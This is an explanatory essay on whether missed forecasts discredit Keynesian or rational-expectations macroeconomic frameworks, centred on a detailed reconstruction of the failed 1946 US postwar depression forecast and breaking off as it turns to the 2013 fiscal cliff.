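# Judging rational-expectations and Keynesian macroeconomic models by their forecast records

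## The two kinds of model and the argument from their track records

Macroeconomists study whole economies, including how much they produce, how many people have work and how fast prices rise. They build models, which are sets of equations linking these quantities, to explain past booms and slumps and to forecast the economy. Each model is based on a framework, a broad theory of how the economy works that can support many different models. Two frameworks have competed since the 1930s. Keynesians, named after the British economist John Maynard Keynes, hold that total spending sets output in the short run and can stay too low for years. Neoclassical economists explain output by the choices of households and firms that plan ahead and make no systematic mistakes about the future.

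Both camps have appealed to the record. US unemployment fell from 17.2 percent in 1939 to 1.2 percent in 1944 while government spending rose from about 16 to 48 percent of output. Economists took this as a great empirical victory for Keynes, according to Luzzetti and Ohanian (2010) in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest, and Money After 75 Years*. Even Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent, two of the sharpest critics of Keynesian models, began *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* by granting how successful Keynesian policy had seemed in the 1960s. Then inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and the critics held that against the Keynesians. Roger Farmer (2012), in *The Evolution of Endogenous Business Cycles*, later made the same kind of argument against rational-expectations models. He argued that they could not explain the slump of 2008, so perhaps the profession had dropped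 Keynes too early.

All of these are versions of the track-record argument, the inference from a framework's past forecasts to whether the framework is true or false. Whether the argument works depends on what the models contain and how they generate forecasts.

### Spending, income and the multiplier

The simplest aggregate Keynesian model, one that links economy-wide totals, has a single main equation:

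$$Y = C(Y) + I + G$$

Y is output, which equals total income because every sale is income to somebody. C is household consumption, I is business investment in plant, equipment and buildings, and G is what the government buys. C(Y) means that households base their spending on their current income. Keynes allowed for other influences too, but many of the economists who developed the theory kept only income.

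Suppose consumption follows a straight line, C = a + cY, where c is the share of each extra dollar that households spend. Solving for output gives

$$Y = \frac{a + I + G}{1 - c}$$

The terms in the numerator are autonomous spending, which the modeller takes as given rather than deriving from income. An extra dollar of autonomous spending raises output by 1/(1 − c) dollars, a number called the multiplier. If c is 0.6, the multiplier is 2.5. When the government buys a dollar's worth of cement, the people at the cement works earn a dollar and spend 60 cents of it, the shopkeepers who receive the 60 cents spend 36 cents, and so on, for a total of $2.50. In a real economy, taxes and imports take money out of every round, so practical estimates are lower. The calculation also assumes that there are idle workers and machines, and that prices and interest rates don't change as spending rises.

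The multiplier also magnifies forecasting mistakes. A forecaster who guesses investment $10 billion too high will forecast output $25 billion too high, even if every equation in the model is right.

The main neoclassical objection to this simple model starts from the fact that nobody in it thinks about the future. Milton Friedman argued in 1957 that people spend according to what they expect to be able to afford over the long run. In the encyclopedia entry *Rational Expectations*, Sargent explains that, on this view, a temporary tax cut hardly changes anyone's wealth, so it hardly changes consumption and has a smaller multiplier. Sargent judges from the evidence that Friedman's theory "works well but imperfectly".

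### Animal spirits

The equation takes investment as given. Keynes discussed investment more fully in chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). An investor ought to know what a factory will earn over decades, but Keynes thought we have little basis, and sometimes none, for estimating the yield of a railway or a copper mine even ten years ahead. So people conventionally assume that the present state of affairs will continue unless they have a particular reason to expect a change. Because they hold this assumption without much conviction, market opinion can swing violently on news that hardly matters.

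Keynes argued that even without speculators, most decisions with long consequences come from animal spirits, "a spontaneous urge to action rather than inaction", and not from multiplying each possible gain by its probability and adding up. He thought a new enterprise rests on exact calculation only a little more than an expedition to the South Pole does. If spirits sink and people have only arithmetic to go on, enterprise dies away, so the fear of a Labour government or a New Deal can depress investment although nobody has calculated a loss. But Keynes added that not everything depends on waves of irrational psychology, since long-term expectations are often steady and people calculate where they can.

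Keynes argued that investors act on "animal spirits" because the probabilities a careful investor would need do not exist, not because investors are stupid. Economists now use the phrase more loosely, for any model in which mood or rules of thumb drive demand.

### Rational expectations

A quarter of a century later John Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, took almost the opposite line: economic models, Muth thought, did not assume enough rationality. Muth's hypothesis is that people's expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. For a price p it reads

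$$p^e_t = E[\,p_t \mid \text{information available at } t-1\,]$$

The price people expect (on the left) equals the average price that the model implies, given what anyone could know one period earlier. Actual prices will differ from it only by errors that nobody could have foreseen.

Muth's example is a farm market. Farmers must decide how many hogs to raise before they know the price. Measure everything as a distance from its normal level. Buyers want less when the price is high, so demand is −βp. Farmers raise more when they expect a high price, so supply is γpᵉ + u, where u is luck with weather or disease. Setting supply equal to demand gives

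$$p_t = -\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,p^e_t - \frac{1}{\beta}\,u_t$$

Now let γ/β be one half, and suppose hogs sell this year for $20 above the normal price. If every farmer expects the same price next year, they all raise more hogs, and the price averages $10 below normal. Anyone could have predicted this error, and a farmer who did could make money by doing the opposite of the neighbours. Muth argues that such opportunities do not last. The only expectation that is right on average is the normal price, because zero is the only deviation from normal that equals minus one half of itself.

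Muth did not claim that farmers solve equations, that their forecasts are accurate, or that they agree with each other. The paper also gives some evidence. In surveys, the average expectation of firms was more accurate than simple extrapolation, and hog cycles last longer than they would if farmers always expected last year's price. The most interesting result for later arguments is that when shocks last, the rational forecast is a weighted average of past prices, which other economists were already using as a rule of thumb. But Muth's weights depend on the supply and demand coefficients, so the rule should change when they do.

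Lucas extended the idea from hog markets to the whole economy in the 1970s. If expectations are rational, a government cannot keep raising output by fooling people about inflation, since their errors are by definition unpredictable. Sargent illustrates this with the saying attributed to Lincoln that you cannot fool all of the people all of the time. Under rational expectations, people make mistakes, but not persistently in the same direction. The same reasoning led to the Lucas critique, which holds that relations estimated under one policy may fail under another because people's expectations change.

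The word "rational" can mislead, because the assumption is that people's forecasts match the model's. If the model is wrong about the world, their expectations are wrong in the same way, so the assumption does not guarantee that the model will forecast well.

### Two divisions that people often run together

A macroeconomic model can be both Keynesian and built on rational expectations, because how people form expectations is a separate question from whether weak demand can hold output down. Economists have built models with most combinations of answers to the two questions.

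The purest neoclassical case is the real business cycle model that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1982. Households and firms optimise (make the best choices open to them), prices adjust freely, and booms and slumps come from changes in productivity. Monetary and fiscal policy play no role. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models developed from it. In these, optimising households and firms, usually with rational expectations, respond to random shocks. Cochrane (2014), in *Lucas and Sargent Revisited*, points out that the New Keynesians kept nearly all of these ingredients and added sticky prices. In a New Keynesian model, a fall in demand lowers output because firms are slow to cut their prices, but expectations stay rational, so Keynes's "animal spirits" play no part.

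Economists can also add rational expectations to Keynesian models. The large Keynesian models of the 1960s represented expectations with fixed formulas. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes a way to run such models with rational expectations instead and applies it to versions of two of them, including the FRB-MIT-Penn model, which the Federal Reserve helped develop.

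A model can combine rational expectations with animal spirits. Farmer and Guo (1994), in *Real Business Cycles and the Animal Spirits Hypothesis*, changed the real business cycle model in one respect: they gave the economy increasing returns, so that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Each firm becomes more productive when the others are busy. If investors expect a boom, they invest, productivity rises, and the boom arrives. Pessimistic expectations are self-fulfilling in the same way. The equations allow many paths back to the same long-run state, and beliefs determine which one the economy takes. The model produces business cycles even with no shocks to technology or tastes, and it matched the broad pattern of US data better than the two more standard models they compared it with. However, its economy always stays close to an efficient state. Farmer (2020), in *The Indeterminacy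 School in Macroeconomics*, concedes that such models cannot explain the lasting mass unemployment of the 1930s.

The Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe doubts that rational expectations are compatible with waves of optimism and pessimism, because people who understand the whole economy have little reason to fall into moods. In his *Animal Spirits and Monetary Policy* (2008), people understand only fragments of it. Some always forecast output above its normal level by an amount g, the rest forecast it below by the same amount, and people gradually switch to whichever rule has had the smaller errors lately. If 70 percent are optimists and g is two points, the market expects output 0.8 points above normal. That expectation raises spending, which makes the optimists' forecasts more accurate and turns more people into optimists, until bad shocks make those forecasts less accurate. Random shocks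 with no pattern still produce long waves in this model, while the same equations under rational expectations show no clear cycle.

De Grauwe's models keep the standard demand and supply equations, which economists can derive from households maximising utility and firms maximising profit, so they are not the complete break with optimising behaviour they are often taken for. Only the forecasts are rules of thumb. De Grauwe adds them afterwards and admits that nobody yet knows how to derive them from individual psychology. De Grauwe's *Booms and Busts* (2010) is built the same way but uses different rules, with some people expecting a return to normal and others extrapolating the latest figure.

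| Model | How people forecast | Do moods move output? | Can weak demand lower output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early aggregate Keynesian | Barely; they spend out of current income | No; investment is a given number | Yes |
| Real business cycle | Rational expectations | No | No |
| New Keynesian | Rational expectations | No | Yes, while prices or wages lag |
| Farmer and Guo | Rational expectations | Yes | Pessimism can lower it, though all markets clear |
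| De Grauwe | Rules of thumb | Yes | Yes |

A bad forecast from an early aggregate model is no evidence against animal spirits, because the model did not include them. If a New Keynesian model forecasts badly, that might be evidence against Muth's rational-expectations hypothesis, Keynes's theory, or neither.

### How a model produces a forecast

A framework alone does not produce a specific forecast. A forecaster must first estimate its parameters, such as a and c above, from past data, and then supply paths for the variables the model takes from outside, such as government purchases, tax rates and perhaps the price of oil. If the forecaster states these paths as conditions, the result is a conditional forecast, such as what will happen *if* Congress cuts spending by a given amount. Future shocks are unknown, so the forecaster replaces them with their expected value, normally zero, as Muth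 does with the weather.

Finally, the published forecasts of the large Keynesian models of the 1960s depended partly on the judgement of the people running them. The models grew to hundreds of equations, and Luzzetti and Ohanian describe how their operators practised "add-factoring", which meant adjusting an equation by hand, often by changing its constant term, when it gave an implausibly high or low figure.

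Models with rational expectations need the same inputs, but in them the assumed policy path determines both what the government does and what people believe it will do. In a model like Farmer and Guo's, the forecaster must also know which of the many self-fulfilling beliefs will prevail.

Suppose that in the simple model c is 0.6 and, in billions of dollars, a is 200, investment is 300 and government purchases are 500, so output is 2,500. Congress plans to cut purchases by 100, and the model forecasts output of 2,250, but actual output is 2,450. Perhaps Congress cut only 20, investment rose by 80 for unrelated reasons, or households spent 80 more than the estimated equation implied. Any one of these would produce 2,450 even if the theory were correct. Or perhaps the full cut went through, nothing else changed, and the true multiplier is 0.5. Since no positive value of c yields a multiplier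 below one, that would count against the model, unless the central bank had lowered interest rates to revive other spending (economists call this monetary offset). The output figure alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

### The argument in five premises

A critic who argues that a missed forecast discredits a framework needs all five of the premises below. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, independently of the others, should give all five together about a one in three chance. If any premise is false, the framework may still be false, but the missed forecast is not a reason to think so. This applies both when Lucas and Sargent use the 1970s against Keynes and when a Keynesian uses 2008 against rational expectations.

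1. **The forecast came from the framework.** Economists who hold a theory also have hunches, badly estimated equations and a habit of adjusting results by hand. The critic has to show that the theory produced the error, and that other competent users of it would have made the same one. The depression that many Keynesians predicted for 1946 turns on this.

2. **Its conditions were met.** Nobody can mark a conditional forecast wrong if the condition never came about. For the "fiscal cliff", the package of US tax rises and spending cuts due at the start of 2013, one has to check what Congress in the end let through.

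3. **The outcome contradicts the forecast once other influences are allowed for.** Growth after a spending cut does not refute the claim that the cut slowed growth. The relevant comparison is with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the cut, and nobody ever observes that. The automatic US budget cuts of 2013, known as the sequestration, are the usual battleground.

4. **The rival forecast better, or would have.** Every framework has misses, so a list of one side's failures settles little. "Would have" is the slippery part, since a modeller who already knows the outcome can nearly always build a model that fits it. A fair contest also includes a naive benchmark, a simple statistical forecast such as an extrapolation of recent values. If both theories lose to that, it hardly matters which of them came second.

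5. **Better forecasting is a sign of a truer theory.** Muth took something close to this for granted, writing that the only real test is whether theories with rationality explain what we observe better than the alternatives do. But two theories can imply the same observations. Keynesians explain the American boom of the Second World War by government demand that put idle people to work. Luzzetti and Ohanian report a neoclassical account in which the war took so many resources from households that they felt poorer and worked more. Both accounts have output and employment rising with war spending. They disagree about whether the spending left people better off, and the output figures cannot settle that.

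## Was it the theory's forecast? The depression predicted for 1946

In the first half of 1945 the US government was buying nearly half of everything the country produced, and 12 million Americans were in uniform. Both numbers were about to fall sharply, and many Keynesian economists forecast mass unemployment for 1946 because nothing seemed likely to replace so much spending so quickly. Instead, the economy boomed, prices rose and very few people were out of work. In a 2012 blog post, Cochrane counts this forecast among the first great failures of Keynesian economics. Whether the error counts against the theory depends on how the forecasters got their numbers and which of their steps came from Keynes.

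### What economists forecast, and what happened

The most quoted warning came from Paul Samuelson, then a young economist, who in a 1943 essay foresaw "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation which any economy has ever faced". Cafe Hayek's *Post-war "austerity"* (2012), a post on a free-market economics blog, reprints the passage with its conditions: the war would have to end within six months, and the government would have to rush demobilisation, drop price controls and shrink its enormous deficit to about the size of the 1930s deficits. The war lasted about two more years, so strictly speaking the conditions were not met. This is a weak defence of the forecast, though, because the other conditions more or less came true. Soldiers came home ahead of the official schedules, price controls weakened within months, and the federal budget swung from a deficit of over 20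 percent of GDP in fiscal 1945 to a surplus in fiscal 1947, according to another blog post, TheMoneyIllusion's *1946*.

The largest forecasts, of 20 million or more unemployed, came from research units of labour unions and from journalists who wanted deficit spending. That would have been about a third of the labour force. Woytinsky (1947), in *What Was Wrong in Forecasts of Postwar Depression?*, set these forecasts aside as "too poor for a post-mortem". Woytinsky, who had himself predicted a boom, knew of about thirty forecasts, half of depression and half of inflation. Nearly all the depression forecasts came from Keynesians. Most of the forecasts by economists of other schools were right, at least for the transition from war to peace.

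Everett Hagen's forecast has the best-documented workings. Hagen was an official at the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which planned the return to a peacetime economy. Immediately after the Japanese surrender in August 1945, he drew up two projections, one more favourable than the other, using judgements he had collected from other economists. Hagen and Kirkpatrick (1947) print the two projections in *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period*. In both, unemployment reaches 8.1 million in the first quarter of 1946. By the spring of 1947, it falls to 5.6 million in the more favourable projection and rises to 9.3 million in the other.

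Sapir (1949), in *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*, set the favourable projection beside the outcome. Sapir had been an economist at the Bureau of the Budget and had worked on a similar forecast, so the review is partly a confession, and a thorough one. These are the figures for the first quarter of 1946, with dollars in billions at annual rates and people in millions:

| | Forecast | Actual, current prices | Actual, in the forecast's prices |
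|---|---|---|---|
| Gross national product (GNP) | 161.8 | 183.7 | 175.4 |
| Government purchases | 49.0 | 39.6 | 34.7 |
| Private investment, with net exports | 13.3 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Consumer spending | 99.5 | 121.0 | 118.3 |
| Labour force, with armed forces | 62.8 | 59.2 | |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 | |
| Civilian employment | 46.5 | 51.3 | |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 2.7 | |

GNP, a close relative of today's GDP, was then the standard measure of total output. The actual dollar figures are Commerce Department estimates made before the department overhauled the whole series in July 1947. Hagen's forecast used prices from the first half of 1945, so the last column gives Sapir's rough conversion of the actual figures into those prices. Rising prices account for about $8 billion of the $22 billion forecast error, and real output was still 8 percent above the forecast.

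Sapir was more concerned with the direction of the error than its size. The forecasters had told the government to prepare for weak demand and falling prices when demand exceeded the supply of goods.

### How Hagen got 161.8 billion

The model is a slightly fuller version of the simple Keynesian one. Hagen's autonomous items were government purchases (49.0), private investment (13.3), consumer durables such as cars and refrigerators (10.5) and rent (6.0), which total 78.8. Treating car purchases as autonomous made sense because there were almost no new cars and people would buy whatever the factories managed to make, so a forecast of car sales was in effect a forecast of car production.

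Everything else that consumers buy, meaning nondurable goods (food, clothing, petrol) and services, he linked to income in two steps. He first worked out how much disposable income, the income people have left after taxes, households would have at three levels of GNP. He then drew a line through the results. For the first half of 1946 the line is

$$Y_d = 45.2 + 0.468\,\text{GNP}$$

So less than half of each extra dollar of GNP reaches households, because taxes, company savings and lower unemployment benefits absorb the rest. From the record of 1929 to 1940, Commerce Department statisticians had found that households spent about 43 cents of an extra dollar of disposable income on nondurables and 20 cents on services. Putting the two steps together gives

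$$C_{nd} = 36.9 + 0.294\,\text{GNP}$$

Hagen added 2.0 billion for demand that people had put off during the war and subtracted 3.5 billion because many services were still short of staff. Then the whole thing is one equation with one unknown:

$$\text{GNP} = 78.8 - 1.5 + 36.9 + 0.294\,\text{GNP} = 114.2 + 0.294\,\text{GNP}$$

$$\text{GNP} = \frac{114.2}{1 - 0.294} = 161.8$$

The multiplier is 1/0.706, or about 1.42. (Sapir prints the coefficients as 36.8 and 0.293, which makes no practical difference.)

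To convert output into jobs, Hagen assumed that output per hour would fall 6 percent by the autumn of 1946, as people moved from munitions plants to shops and farms, and that the working week would shrink from 44.6 hours towards 40. Dividing civilian output by output per worker gave 46.5 million civilian jobs. He put the labour force at 62.8 million and the armed forces at 8.2 million, which left 8.1 million unemployed.

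### Three ways to repair the forecast

Sapir reran the model for this quarter three times. Each time he corrected one mistake and left Hagen's other numbers alone.

Correcting Hagen's figures for autonomous spending barely improves his forecast. The government bought $9.4 billion less than he expected, businesses invested $9.8 billion more, and the autonomous part of consumption was $2.3 billion higher. These errors nearly cancel, leaving a net error of $2.7 billion, or just under $4 billion of GNP after applying the multiplier. Sapir's own rerun puts GNP at $167 billion.

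Correcting the income line changes the forecast more. Congress cut taxes further and was more generous to veterans than the forecasters had assumed, and the government relaxed its controls on wages and farm prices. Households therefore had more to spend at any given level of GNP. With a rough estimate of the true relation between household income and GNP, the model gives 172 billion.

The remaining repair replaces Hagen's treatment of consumption by category with a single line for all consumer spending, which Sapir fitted to prewar data:

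$$C = 6.80 + 0.05\,t + 0.806\,Y_d$$

Here t is the number of years since 1935. Using Hagen's income line and his 62.3 billion of government purchases and investment, this becomes

$$\text{GNP} = 62.3 + 43.8 + 0.377\,\text{GNP} \approx 170$$

The three repairs improve the forecast by about $5, $10 and $8 billion, but these gains can't simply be added up to explain the $22 billion miss, because the repairs overlap. Some of the corrected autonomous figures are for categories that the single consumption line replaces. Extra income also has a larger effect along that line, where households spend 81 cents of each additional dollar, compared with 63 cents in Hagen's equations. Fast demobilisation is part of two repairs, because it cut the military payroll and raised payments to veterans. Sapir concluded that no single explanation was enough.

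### Why unemployment was so far out

The newspapers focused on the 8 million unemployed, which was the least accurate number in the forecast and the least important in its workings. Hagen expected a civilian labour force of 54.6 million, and the true figure was 54.0 million. This was partly luck, because he had overestimated both the total labour force and the armed forces by about 3 million, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Nearly all of the error in unemployment therefore came from civilian employment, which he had put about 9 percent too low. Only 5 percent of the civilian labour force was in fact unemployed, so this error made his unemployment forecast about three times the true figure.

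Woytinsky, Nienstaedt and colleagues (1947) noticed this at once in *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"*, their discussion of Hagen's paper. Woytinsky remarked that with this method "the most fantastic mistake comes within its legitimate margin of error". He reckoned that a reasonable margin of error was 2 million people for the labour force and 6 million for employment, so unemployment, the difference between them, could be wrong by 8 million either way.

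That condemns the method, as he intended, but it also weakens the case against the theory, because the actual error of 5.4 million lies inside his margin. A forecast of "8 million, give or take 8 million" is too imprecise to be of much use to a government or to refute a theory. The error in GNP and the wrong forecast of inflation are better evidence against the theory.

### What the forecasters got wrong about spending

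Almost all of the forecast error, in dollar terms, was in consumer spending. Klein (1946), in *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product*, attributed the error to consumer spending, and Sapir partly agreed.

The mistake came from a sensible-looking assumption by economists in Washington that wartime spending patterns would last until the factories were making cars again. During the war, people who could not buy cars or refrigerators had not spent the money on other things. Their purchases of food, clothing and other nondurables stayed close to the prewar relation with income, and they put the rest of the money into war bonds and bank accounts. Once the war was over, people spent the money on whatever the shops had, and in early 1946 purchases of nondurables ran 18 percent above the prewar relation.

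Keynes's hypothesis is about total consumption, so households that can't get cars might well buy more restaurant meals. The Washington forecasters had moved away from that hypothesis because of evidence from the war years, and this step did the most damage to their forecast. Sapir tested both the Washington method and the prewar line for total consumption using households' actual income, which removes the errors about taxes and output. For the first quarter of 1946, the Washington method gives consumer spending of $110.8 billion and the prewar line gives $118.6 billion, while the actual figure was $121.0 billion. In the second quarter, the prewar line was off by less than half a billion dollars.

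This gives Keynesians only limited support. The same line had overstated consumption by nearly a fifth for most of the war, when goods were scarce and the government was urging people to save, so forecasters distrusted it. By the end of 1946 spending had moved $5 billion above it. Sapir himself found the idea that consumers had simply returned to an old formula "a little too pat".

Hagen's model also left out much that Keynesian theory can include. Sapir describes it as a truncated Keynesian system, with no lags, expectations or role for wealth. Households ended the war with huge holdings of cash, deposits and bonds, and very little debt. It is hard to prove that these holdings caused the spending. When interviewers asked about 3,000 households early in 1946, most said they did not intend to spend their savings on cars or other goods that year. But Sapir points out that the interviewers did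 not ask the more useful question of whether having money in the bank made people spend a larger share of their pay.

Investment is a bigger gap. Hagen had a survey showing that manufacturers intended to invest two and a half times their average for 1929 to 1940, but he had no equation for how a good year would change those plans. Sales and profits beat expectations, firms invested more, and the total came out 74 percent above the forecast. Sapir attributes much of this to a "bullish" mood. Keynes's chapter on animal spirits is about such moods, but the most widely publicised Keynesian forecast of the decade left them out. However, a forecaster cannot use a theory in which confidence drives investment to work out in August how confident businessmen will be in March.

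Finally, on policy, Hagen assumed that wartime controls on prices and wages would stay roughly as they were. By June 1946 wholesale prices were 7 percent higher than at the end of the war, and expectations of further rises had probably led firms and households to buy early. The forecasters had stated the assumption openly, which is a kind of excuse that comes up again with the budget forecasts of 2013. Clayton Gehman, who commented on Sapir's paper, didn't accept it, arguing that predicting whether the controls would hold was an essential part of forecasting. Some people went further and argued that the gloomy forecasts had helped cause the inflation by frightening the government into cutting taxes and easing controls. Sapir thought this overstated economists' influence.

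### Economists who expected a boom

The biggest problem for the critics is that another Keynesian, Lawrence Klein, forecast the postwar economy correctly at about the same time. Klein had just written his thesis, *The Keynesian Revolution*, under Samuelson and was building a model of the US economy at the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago. Bjerkholt (2014), in *Lawrence R. Klein 1920–2013*, reconstructs the story from letters. In 1945 Albert Hart, who worked for the Committee for Economic Development, asked Klein to try the model on the postwar economy. Hart recalled that Klein leaned towards the pessimists and warned that the model might be biased towards depression, because its data ran from 1921 to 1941. A few days later Klein came back, surprised that the model had given the opposite result. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who had attended some of Klein's presentations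 in Washington, wrote in February 1946 that Klein had forecast strong inflationary pressure and almost no rise in unemployment.

The evidence for Klein's forecast is incomplete. Klein never published it, because the model was unfinished and the data were shaky. Hart wrote up the calculations thirty years later, but the journal *Econometrica* rejected the paper. Haavelmo's letter came after the first results were in. Economists therefore can't score Klein's numbers against Hagen's item by item, as they could with the models Klein built later. Still, Sapir, who had no reason to flatter a rival, confirmed in print that Klein had made the forecast in the summer of 1945, had kept it "under lock and key", and had come much closer than the Washington forecasters.

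Other people came closer too, by quite different methods. Woytinsky studied what had happened after earlier wars, above all the First World War. He argued that a consumer in peacetime saves for a rainy day but in wartime "saves mainly for a bright day", when there will be cars and houses to buy again. Rufus Tucker published a projection in January 1945 that he described as less "superficially scientific" than Hagen's. The Econometric Institute, a private firm, sold forecasts to businesses without explaining how it made them. Sapir's review, with the comments on it, allows a comparison of unemployment forecasts:

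| Forecaster | Period | Unemployed, forecast (millions) | Unemployed, actual (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagen | Year to June 1946 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Tucker | Year to June 1946 | 4.15 | 2.1 |
| Woytinsky | August 1946 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Econometric Institute | May 1946 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The ranking changes for output. For the year to June 1946, in early 1945 prices, Tucker's GNP forecast was $10.5 billion too high and Hagen's was $11.1 billion too low, so their errors were almost the same size. Woytinsky's GNP forecast for 1946 was $5 billion lower than Hagen's, even though his unemployment forecast was the most accurate. He combined low output with very low unemployment by assuming that output per worker would drop much further than it did. Woytinsky had good reasons for expecting a boom, but his unemployment forecast was accurate partly by accident, because these two errors offset each other.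 Sapir nevertheless conceded that Woytinsky was probably right that the model builders had done worst of all.

### The critics' case

Cochrane thinks Klein's post-mortem missed the real fault, which was the assumption that consumption depends on current income. In Cochrane's view it never did, and Friedman's long-run theory fitted returning soldiers as well as anyone. Sapir's figures are a problem for this argument, since total spending in the first half of 1946 stayed within 2 percent of a line based on current income. But two quarters are little evidence, and Friedman's theory can also explain the years when that line failed, because families who regard war wages as temporary will save a lot of them. Rationing explains those years just as well, and we can't tell from economy-wide totals which explanation is right.

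Moser (2026), in *The Mystery of the Missing Depression*, makes a broader case, drawing on the economists Richard Vedder and Lowell Gallaway. They argue against the usual explanation of the boom, pent-up consumer demand, because unemployment was low well before such demand could have had any effect. Moser dates the real surge in consumption to late 1946 and 1947, but the quarterly figures do not support that dating. In constant prices, consumer spending was already 14 percent higher in the first quarter of 1946 than in the first half of 1945, and investment had more than quadrupled.

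Another of Vedder and Gallaway's arguments is stronger. Even with those increases, private spending had replaced only about half of the 64 billion of government purchases that had disappeared, yet there was no mass unemployment. Much of the explanation is that people left the labour force. Between the first half of 1945 and the first quarter of 1946, the armed forces shrank by 7 million, civilian employment hardly changed, and unemployment rose by less than 2 million. The other 5 million or so were no longer working or looking for work. Hagen reckoned that between 1.5 and 2 million of them were veterans resting before they looked for a job, and many women who had joined the labour force during the war left it again. Working hours also fell. Hagen had allowed for shorter hours and some departures, but not for the veterans' rest.

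Moser also objects that people cannot have been spending their wartime savings, because total savings grew from 151 billion dollars in November 1945 to 168.5 billion at the end of 1947. But a family with plenty in the bank can spend much more just by adding less to its savings each month, and households cut their saving from 25.5 percent of income in 1944 to 9.5 percent in 1946.

Higgs (1992), in *Wartime Prosperity*, disputes the output figures. In 1944 the government was buying about half of output at prices that officials helped set, and nobody knows what a bomber is worth to the people who paid for it. Higgs calls the usual picture of wartime prosperity followed by a worse late 1940s "indefensible as a description of economic well-being". Estimates of the fall in output also vary widely. Moser quotes official figures showing that real GDP fell 20.6 percent from 1945 to 1946 while its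 private part rose 29.5 percent. A reader at TheMoneyIllusion put the fall in real GDP at just over 12 percent. Sapir estimated at the time that real GNP fell 15 percent between the first half of 1945 and the first quarter of 1946; Hagen had forecast a 22 percent fall. If the 20.6 percent figure is accurate, the Keynesians were probably roughly right about the fall in output, though few critics want to say so.

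The measurement problem also affects Hagen's forecast of jobs. If war production made output per worker look too high, any given output would have required more workers than he thought. Sapir mentions an alternative estimate in which output per hour fell by 10 percent rather than 6, and says that using it would have added 2.4 million jobs to the forecast for the spring of 1946. Still, counts of people are easier to trust than the value of tanks, so unemployment remains the fairest outcome to judge by, and Hagen's unemployment forecast was badly wrong.

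According to a later post on Cafe Hayek, Higgs attributes the boom to a recovery in investors' confidence. He argues that they had held back in the 1930s because they feared higher taxes and more government control, and that they regained confidence after Roosevelt died in April 1945 and the Republicans won Congress in November 1946. The election came too late to explain the winter of 1945–46, and Vedder and Gallaway raise the same sort of objection to pent-up demand. Roosevelt's death and the tax cuts of 1945 did come in time. Moser's main evidence of early optimism is a *Fortune* poll from May 1944, in which more than half of executives expected their companies to do better after the war than before it. They were comparing it with the Depression, so this did not take much optimism. The manufacturers whom the Commerce Department surveyed in 1945 expected sales consistent with a GNP of only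 about 150 billion, less than Hagen forecast.

Money was almost entirely missing from the discussion, and Clark Warburton, another of Hagen's discussants, complained about it. He compared the forecasters to people who predict the height of a crop from the usual proportions of roots, stalks and heads, and never ask about the rain. He wrote that the country had built a rain-making machine in 1913, the Federal Reserve, and that it had been flooding the fields for two years.

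### Can a framework forecast anything by itself?

One reply to judging a theory by its forecasts is that people make the predictions, using a framework along with data, guesses and habits. Hagen and Klein provide an unusually good test of this. Both were Keynesians working in the summer of 1945, and Klein at first shared the general expectation of a slump. Yet Hagen forecast 8 million unemployed and Klein forecast a boom, so Keynesian theory alone cannot have produced the 8 million. That figure depended mostly on auxiliary assumptions, the ones a forecaster adds to a theory to get a number out of it. Hagen's covered consumption by category, investment plans, price controls, taxes, demobilisation and productivity.

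Woytinsky was attacking the Keynesians, but his diagnosis, if correct, also puts the fault more in the economists than in the theory. He suspected that they had first liked the conclusion for social and political reasons and then picked the equations that led to it. Klein is a counterexample, at least as Hart remembered it, since he disliked his answer and reported it anyway.

Klein hoped that good methods would make forecasts depend less on the forecaster. Commenting on Sapir's paper, he objected to its description of forecasting as an art and wrote that policy needs tools "that will yield the same result in the hands of different manipulators". Morris Copeland, another commentator, answered that judgement is unavoidable because somebody has to choose the model, decide whether it still applies, and guess at next year's investment. Neither could point to a model that had avoided such judgement.

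Taken literally, however, the claim that only people make predictions is too strong, because it means that no run of failures could count against a framework and no success could count for one. Keynesians could not claim Klein's forecast either. The later Cafe Hayek post makes the point about successes, arguing that Klein was right that there would be no slump but that this does not show he was right about why.

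A more reasonable test is how well many competent people forecast using the same framework, and here Woytinsky's count is the best evidence the critics have. Around fifteen economists or groups forecast a depression, and nearly all of them were Keynesians. The count deserves some discount because Woytinsky sorted the forecasts himself, after the event, and his own was among the correct ones. The Washington forecasts were also not independent. Sapir reveals that the forecasters had agreed on methods and assumptions in an interdepartmental committee, so their forecasts are closer to one forecast than to many. The count still matters, though, because several people on the list, such as Michał Kalecki and the London economist R. G. D. Allen, worked outside the Washington agencies and got the same result.

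The Keynesian models of 1945 probably made it easy to overlook the savings that people had built up. As Gehman noted, the models tracked flows of income and spending but not stocks, such as inventories, factory capacity and the money supply. An economist using only flows could account for the loss of government orders but not for those savings. This is a fault in the early aggregate Keynesian models, and 1946 is good evidence against them. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that demand sets output in the short run, because a model that includes wealth can keep that idea and still predict a boom.

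The failed forecast of a depression in 1946 is not evidence for rational expectations, because no one made a rational-expectations forecast at the time. Muth's paper did not appear until 1961. The accurate forecasts for 1946 came from people who had studied earlier wars, one private firm that did not disclose its methods, and Klein. The neoclassical account of the war that Luzzetti and Ohanian describe fits 1946 rather well when applied in reverse. When the government takes fewer resources, households feel richer, consume more and work less, as they did in 1946. But economists developed that account long afterwards, when they already knew what had happened.

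## Were the conditions met? The fiscal cliff of 2013

Hagen assumed that price controls would last into 1946, and part of his error is excusable because they weakened. Keynesians have a much better excuse of this kind for 2013, because Congress cancelled most of the tax rises and spending cuts that the best-known forecast of a recession was based on.

That forecast was conditional, so it is false only if the government carried out the policy it assumed and the predicted result did not follow. Governments, though, tend to carry out only part of such a policy. To score the forecast fairly, we then need to know how large the actual policy change was and what the theory implies for a change of that size.

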